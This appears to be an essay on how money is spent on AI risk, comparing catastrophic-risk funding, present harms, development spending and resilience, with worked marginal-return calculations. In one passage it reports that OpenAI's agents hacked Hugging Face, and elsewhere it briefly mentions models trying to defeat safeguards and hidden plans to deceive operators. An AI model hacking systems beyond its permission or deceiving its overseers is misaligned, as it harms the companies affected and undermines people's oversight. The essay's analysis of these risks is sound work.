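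The spending also did not necessarily draw attention to AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for standing up to Trump's MAGA movement, while another ad funded by an AI super PAC called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Viewers of either ad could easily have missed its connection to AI.

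Voters were paying attention to AI, though not in the way its investors wanted. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, the most the industry spent on any competitive general-election race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

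Observers also disagree about how to classify some of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's gifts, as a single attempt to buy influence. Supporters of AI safety would count Anthropic's gifts as money for reducing risk. Critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business. A rule could both reduce risk and help Anthropic's business, so the company's motive doesn't settle whether the money makes people safer.

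### How opposition changes the return on a dollar

Opposition also affects what a donor can achieve by supporting a law. Suppose, as a simplification, that a bill's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent on it. The value of another dollar to supporters then depends on how much both sides have spent. In each row, supporters have already spent $20 million.

| Opponents' spending | Chance of passing | Gain from another $1m of support |
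|---|---|---|
| $2m | 91% | 0.4 percentage points |
| $20m | 50% | 1.2 percentage points |
| $60m | 25% | 0.9 percentage points |
| $200m | 9% | 0.4 percentage points |

The extra $1 million does the most good when the two sides are evenly matched. It does about a third as much when opponents have spent very little, or when they have spent ten times as much as supporters. Someone who knew only that supporters had spent $20 million could not tell which of these cases applied.

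The gain also depends on how opponents react. If they match the extra $1 million in the second row, the bill's chance of passing stays at 50%. Total spending rises by $2 million, but the donor gains nothing unless the opponents had to take their $1 million from another campaign.

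## Which AI risks do the competing arguments show to be underfunded?

Catastrophic risks attract most of the philanthropic money, while present harms seem to attract most of the laws and public concern. Advocates on either side can therefore find a figure that makes their work look neglected. But their conclusions also depend on premises that budgets cannot establish, about ethics, the size of the risks and what more work would achieve.

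### Catastrophic risks are underfunded for their size

Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours both argue that work on catastrophic risks needs many more resources. Their argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Few people and little money go towards preventing one.
- More people and money would make a catastrophe less likely.
- The same people and money would do less good elsewhere.

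Counts of money and staff can show that few resources go towards prevention, but not how likely a catastrophe is, whether more work would help, or what the resources would achieve elsewhere.

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* relies on staff counts. It estimates that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic AI risks in 2022, and cites a 2025 count of 1,100. It estimates that the true number is a few thousand, partly because the 2025 count covered only organisations that say they work on AI safety. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

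These counts depend on definitions as much as the funding totals do. In a comment on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier version of 80,000 Hours' case, its author explains that a strict count excludes people still training for the field, and even the time spent writing the article. The counts also suggest that the field is becoming less neglected. If the figures of 300 and 1,100 are comparable and returns are logarithmic, an additional worker now achieves about 27% as much as one did in 2022, unless the danger has grown or the work has become easier.

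Coefficient Giving argues that both have happened. In October 2025 it pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. It also cited a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, who estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times as high by 2028 if an AI system could match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, the leading models had some of these abilities. This is better evidence of danger than any budget, but its importance depends on the starting risk. A fivefold increase adds 0.04 percentage points to a risk of 0.01%, but four points to a risk of 1%.

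To show that money helps, Coefficient lists results from ten years of grants. It paid for Cybench, a test of models' hacking abilities that developers use before release. It also supported Redwood Research's work on safeguards that keep working even if a model tries to defeat them. The training programme MATS reports that 80% of its former participants work in AI safety and security. So grants can produce useful tests and trained researchers. It is much harder to say how far these have lowered the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can observe that chance directly. Researchers are divided on this point. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but most also thought that alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend, was harder than other problems in the field.

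The argument often relies on a small reduction in the probability of an enormous harm. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the advisory panel of mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute despite being unsure how much to worry. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

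That figure assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 1% risk, they would save about 80,000 lives in expectation. If either reduction cost $1 billion, the price per expected life saved would be about $125 in the first case and $12,500 in the second. Both are far below the $10 million that American agencies would pay to prevent a death, but the difference would matter a great deal to a donor who could save lives cheaply in other ways. Nobody has shown that mathematicians could achieve either reduction, and Tsimerman himself thinks a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more.

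### Present harms fall on people with little power

Advocates for people AI already harms start with documented damage. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist and the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, says that AI could "kill us slowly". In *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System*, Bovell (2026) discusses with her how algorithms score people, data brokers trade their information and biometric systems watch them, often without their knowledge. People can't challenge a score they don't know about, and many who learn of one can't afford a lawyer.

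AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated systems, also makes power central to its case. In Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, the group says it takes long-term risks seriously but wants to start from people's rights and from the imbalance of power between companies, governments and the communities they affect. It has investigated algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, it found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates.

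The conclusion that such work needs more money holds only if the harms are serious, the victims cannot secure protection for themselves, society owes them that protection, and more money would provide it. A small budget is consistent with these claims, but also with a problem that is cheap to solve or that a public agency already handles.

The claim about power fills a gap in the argument from budgets by explaining why other funders might overlook good opportunities. Disregard for poor or marginalised people would be one of the bad reasons for neglect that 80,000 Hours looks for. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly regulators correct equally harmful errors in software that affects richer and poorer people. Much faster correction of mortgage software than of benefits software would support the claim.

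The powerlessness of those affected can also be a reason to fund work on catastrophic risks. People who will be born in 2060 cannot vote, sue or lobby today, and a catastrophe could prevent them from being born or ruin their lives. But a catastrophe in the next decade would also kill the rich and powerful, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it, and much less reason to fix a benefits system they will never use.

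If society has a duty to protect people, it underfunds that protection when it spends less than meeting the duty would cost. Suppose a country spends $10 million a year investigating complaints about automated benefits decisions, but would need $30 million to investigate every credible one. It is $20 million short, regardless of how much funding AI safety receives.

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, thinks the source of the money matters as well as the amount. Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, asked her what American science needed to change. She said that its incentives should not come from companies or the military and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". By this standard, a large gift from someone newly rich from AI could double the budget for present harms without solving the main problem. Gebru also praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that builds tools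 for reviving languages on a small budget, so a small budget does not necessarily mean that an organisation is failing.

### Both kinds of work are small beside AI development

Another argument compares funding for all work on AI risks with spending on building AI. In Huo (2026), *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers say that the leading companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. They were concerned partly because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that for each dollar spent on making AI more capable, only "a tiny fraction" goes towards preparing institutions to use it safely.

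The gap is large, but a precise ratio is hard to calculate. Anthropic's listing and private placement raised $119.5 billion, about 65 times what Manifund expects the funders it lists to give AI safety in 2026. But Anthropic will not spend all that money in one year, and it will probably spend some on serving customers rather than building better models. Yearly research budgets would measure development spending better, but the safety figure would still omit the companies' own safety work.

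Even an accurate ratio would be a good standard only under certain conditions. By the earlier formula, the next dollar of safety work is worth I·p′(r), the problem's scale times the slope of the returns curve at current safety spending, r. Suppose that each dollar of development spending creates c dollars of expected harm, so that I = cD, where D is total development spending. If returns to safety work are logarithmic, p′(r) = k/r. The next dollar of safety work then prevents this much harm:

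c × k × D/r

Under these assumptions, the ratio of development spending to safety spending does track the return on the next dollar. If companies double their development spending while safety spending stays the same, another dollar of safety work becomes twice as valuable.

However, the ratio alone cannot show whether that dollar is worth spending. If D/r is 65, c is $0.10 and k is 0.01, the next dollar prevents only 6.5 cents of harm, so safety spending is already too high. If D/r is still 65 but c is $1 and k is 0.1, the next dollar prevents $6.50 of harm, so safety spending is too low.

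The assumption that harm grows with development spending is also more plausible for some kinds of work than others. If companies release twice as many models, outside testers probably have about twice as much to do. But a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, if discovered, may work on many new models at little extra cost. The danger also depends on what the development money is spent on, since training a system that can design viruses creates a different danger from running a customer-service chatbot.

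Critics can also want safety to have a higher share of AI spending without wanting larger safety budgets. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports that Gebru thinks the industry's data centres are not really necessary. Building fewer would raise safety's share even if no laboratory hired another safety researcher. That higher share would reflect a real improvement if the data centres create much of the danger, but not if they mostly run harmless services. Either way, comparing safety spending with development spending does not help a donor divide money between present harms and catastrophic risks.

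### Too much money or influence for catastrophic risks

AlgorithmWatch asks for more work on present harms, and Loi and colleagues also argue that the philosophy behind much catastrophic-risk work receives "outsized resources" and influence. They particularly object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If a calculation counts everyone who might ever live, even a 1% chance of extinction can outweigh any harm to people alive now. Rights will then be outweighed in almost every comparison, because dignity and justice are hard to include in the calculation. Loi and colleagues also say that the probabilities are personal judgements collected from experts rather than observed frequencies.

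They argue that this way of thinking suits AI companies. Rules against present harms can cost a company money now, while extinction poses comparatively little financial threat, since profits continue if AI remains under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for the damage its products already do.

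To support the claim about resources, Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given for AI safety, according to a 2023 forum post. To support the claim about influence, they cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru also accuses AI companies' leaders of describing faulty products as superintelligent and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Gebru calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

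A good reply to the objection about future people is that someone can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. Gowers's eight million are all alive today, and Jones's model justified large budgets without counting future generations. But Gowers and Jones also rely on a probability of extinction, so this reply doesn't answer the complaint about personal judgements.

Supporters of safety work can reply that refusing to give a probability does not avoid the decision about how much to spend. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk were too small, or too hard to reduce, to justify any spending. It could instead choose precautions that make sense across a wide range of probabilities. That would fit AlgorithmWatch's position fairly well, since the group accepts that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are justified.

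Gebru's argument about companies' interests is only partly convincing, because it fits self-regulation much better than binding safety laws. A company may well prefer voluntary safety research to legal liability. But Leading the Future, the industry's largest political network, spent heavily against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's safety law. It would have had little reason to do so if concern about catastrophe simply served the industry.

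Critics also need to separate money from influence. One fellow in the right Senate office might affect policy more than $100 million of laboratory research, so cutting research grants might not reduce political influence. The timing of the Heinrich case also doesn't show that Katz changed any policy. Researchers could compare the bills and hearings of offices that had such fellows with those of similar offices without them. If present harms received less attention after the fellows arrived, that would be much better evidence of harm than the size of a foundation's grants.

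Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with advanced AI and has left the debate to others. If so, this is another reason why one side may have so much influence, and critics could gain influence by taking part, without anyone cutting the safety budget. The argument does not describe AlgorithmWatch well, because AlgorithmWatch explicitly calls for urgent rules on highly capable models. It may apply better to critics who expect the technology to fail.

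Different kinds of research may compete more directly for money inside AI companies. Loi and colleagues worry that extinction research takes resources from work on dangers such as emotional manipulation of users. Their evidence is that job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 included fewer research posts on AI's effects on society. But vacancies show only where a company wants to add people. A breakdown of existing research staff by subject over several years would show whether one kind of work had grown at the other's expense.

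### The missing money may be for resilience

Both sides of the funding comparison may overlook the largest gap. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. For example, a hospital that keeps offline backups can continue treating patients after a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious code.

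Their case depends on two expectations. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely only on making models safe or keeping them away from dangerous people. They also think that how quickly AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Institutions therefore need to prepare and have an opportunity to do so.

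The idea predates their article. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding dangerous abilities and changing how developers build or release models, and argued that society should also get better at adapting to the models that do spread. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adds that pre-release tests predict harm poorly, because harm also depends on how many people use a model, for what, and in what surroundings.

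Whether anyone catches a flaw in an AI tool can depend on where it is used. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. A hospital with staff who check such a tool against its own patients could discover the problem early, while a hospital without those checks might use it for years without noticing.

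Kapoor and colleagues give no spending figure to support their claim that resilience is "most neglected". The claim depends heavily on what counts as resilience. The American cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies discussed earlier received about $4.7 billion for fiscal 2024, more than twice what Manifund expects its listed funders to give AI safety in 2026. Much of that money helps society withstand attacks, and part of the OpenAI Foundation's planned $25 billion is also for resilience. If all this counts as resilience funding, resilience may receive more money than any other defence against AI risks.

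The claim is more plausible for narrower problems. A vaccine agency doesn't help a court handle a flood of convincing fake evidence, or help a benefits office notice that its software has started to reject the wrong people. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* offers a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is. If an assessment found that most courts had no way to check suspect recordings, a funder could ask how much it would cost to give them one, which would be more useful to know than a funding total for "resilience".

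Kapoor and colleagues published their argument to announce STABL, a new research organisation that will work on these questions. They know the subject well, but they also have a reason to present it as neglected, much as Coefficient does when it advises donors on AI safety.

Resilience also has limits against catastrophic risks, because a country can rebuild after a cyberattack but not after human extinction. Prevention may matter much more than recovery when the risk is an AI system that people can no longer stop, and Kapoor and colleagues do include alignment in their proposed mix of defences.

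Some catastrophic risks may also be more neglected than others. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, but only tens work on many other risks.

### Present harms that make catastrophe more likely

The two-way split also misleads if present harms can lead to catastrophe. Loi and colleagues describe one possible path, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation the world cannot deal with threats to its survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, but say that longtermists give it far less attention.

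A risk that leads to harm only through several steps can still matter if the final harm is large enough. Suppose a programme against abusive surveillance lowers the chance of serious democratic decline by 1 percentage point, such a decline raises the chance that international cooperation on AI fails by 20 points, and that failure raises the chance of extinction by 5 points. The programme then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.01 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each of the three effects were half as strong, the programme would save 100,000.

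All these numbers are invented, and Loi and colleagues distrust exactly this kind of calculation. They admit that the argument needs empirical research, although they are discussing whether longtermists overlook complex paths, not proposing a particular estimate. Researchers might usefully test whether governments that use AI to suppress critics later become less willing to share information about dangerous models or accept inspections. The link between cooperation and survival would be much harder to test.

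Addressing current harms could reduce catastrophic risks more directly by changing how companies test their models. If courts make a developer pay when its chatbot harms users, the developer has a reason to test later models more carefully, and some of those tests may reveal catastrophic dangers. Research on catastrophic risks can also help with current harms. A method that shows why a model made a decision could help researchers find both a hidden plan to deceive the model's operators and an unfair reason for rejecting a loan.

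Like cyber-defence, such work is hard to classify under a single heading when calculating funding shares. If $20 million spent on lawsuits over chatbots reduces both kinds of risk, counting it all as spending on present harms understates the effort against catastrophe. Counting it in full under both headings would make the shares add up to more than 100%. A donor can avoid this problem by estimating both benefits of a project and adding them together.

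The positions use different standards of neglect, so different findings would change them:

| Position | Standard of neglect | Key premise | Best evidence | Finding that would change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks need more money | Spending is low for the expected harm | More work would noticeably lower a substantial risk | Models' growing biological abilities, and grants that produced useful safety tests | The risk is tiny, or further research would barely reduce it |
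| Present harms need more money | People lack protection that society owes them | Victims have too little power to secure that protection | Documented cases of biased and unreliable systems | Public bodies already protect poorer victims well, or more money would not help them |
| Both need more beside AI development | Spending on protection lags behind development | Danger grows as companies spend more on development | Researchers' warnings that safety is falling behind | Danger does not grow with development, or companies' own safety work keeps pace with it |
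| Catastrophic-risk work already has too much | Its money or influence displaces better work | Other work would receive the resources or attention | Safety funders' access to policymakers | Institutions do as much about present harms after safety funders gain influence |
| Societal resilience needs more money | Institutions cannot withstand likely failures and misuse | Dangerous models will spread despite controls | Tests of models alone predict harm poorly | Existing public spending already provides the missing defences, or controls keep dangerous models from spreading |
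| Work on present harms also prevents catastrophe | Funders overlook one of its benefits | Rights violations weaken cooperation against larger threats | A plausible but untested causal path | Rights violations have little effect on governments' ability to cooperate |
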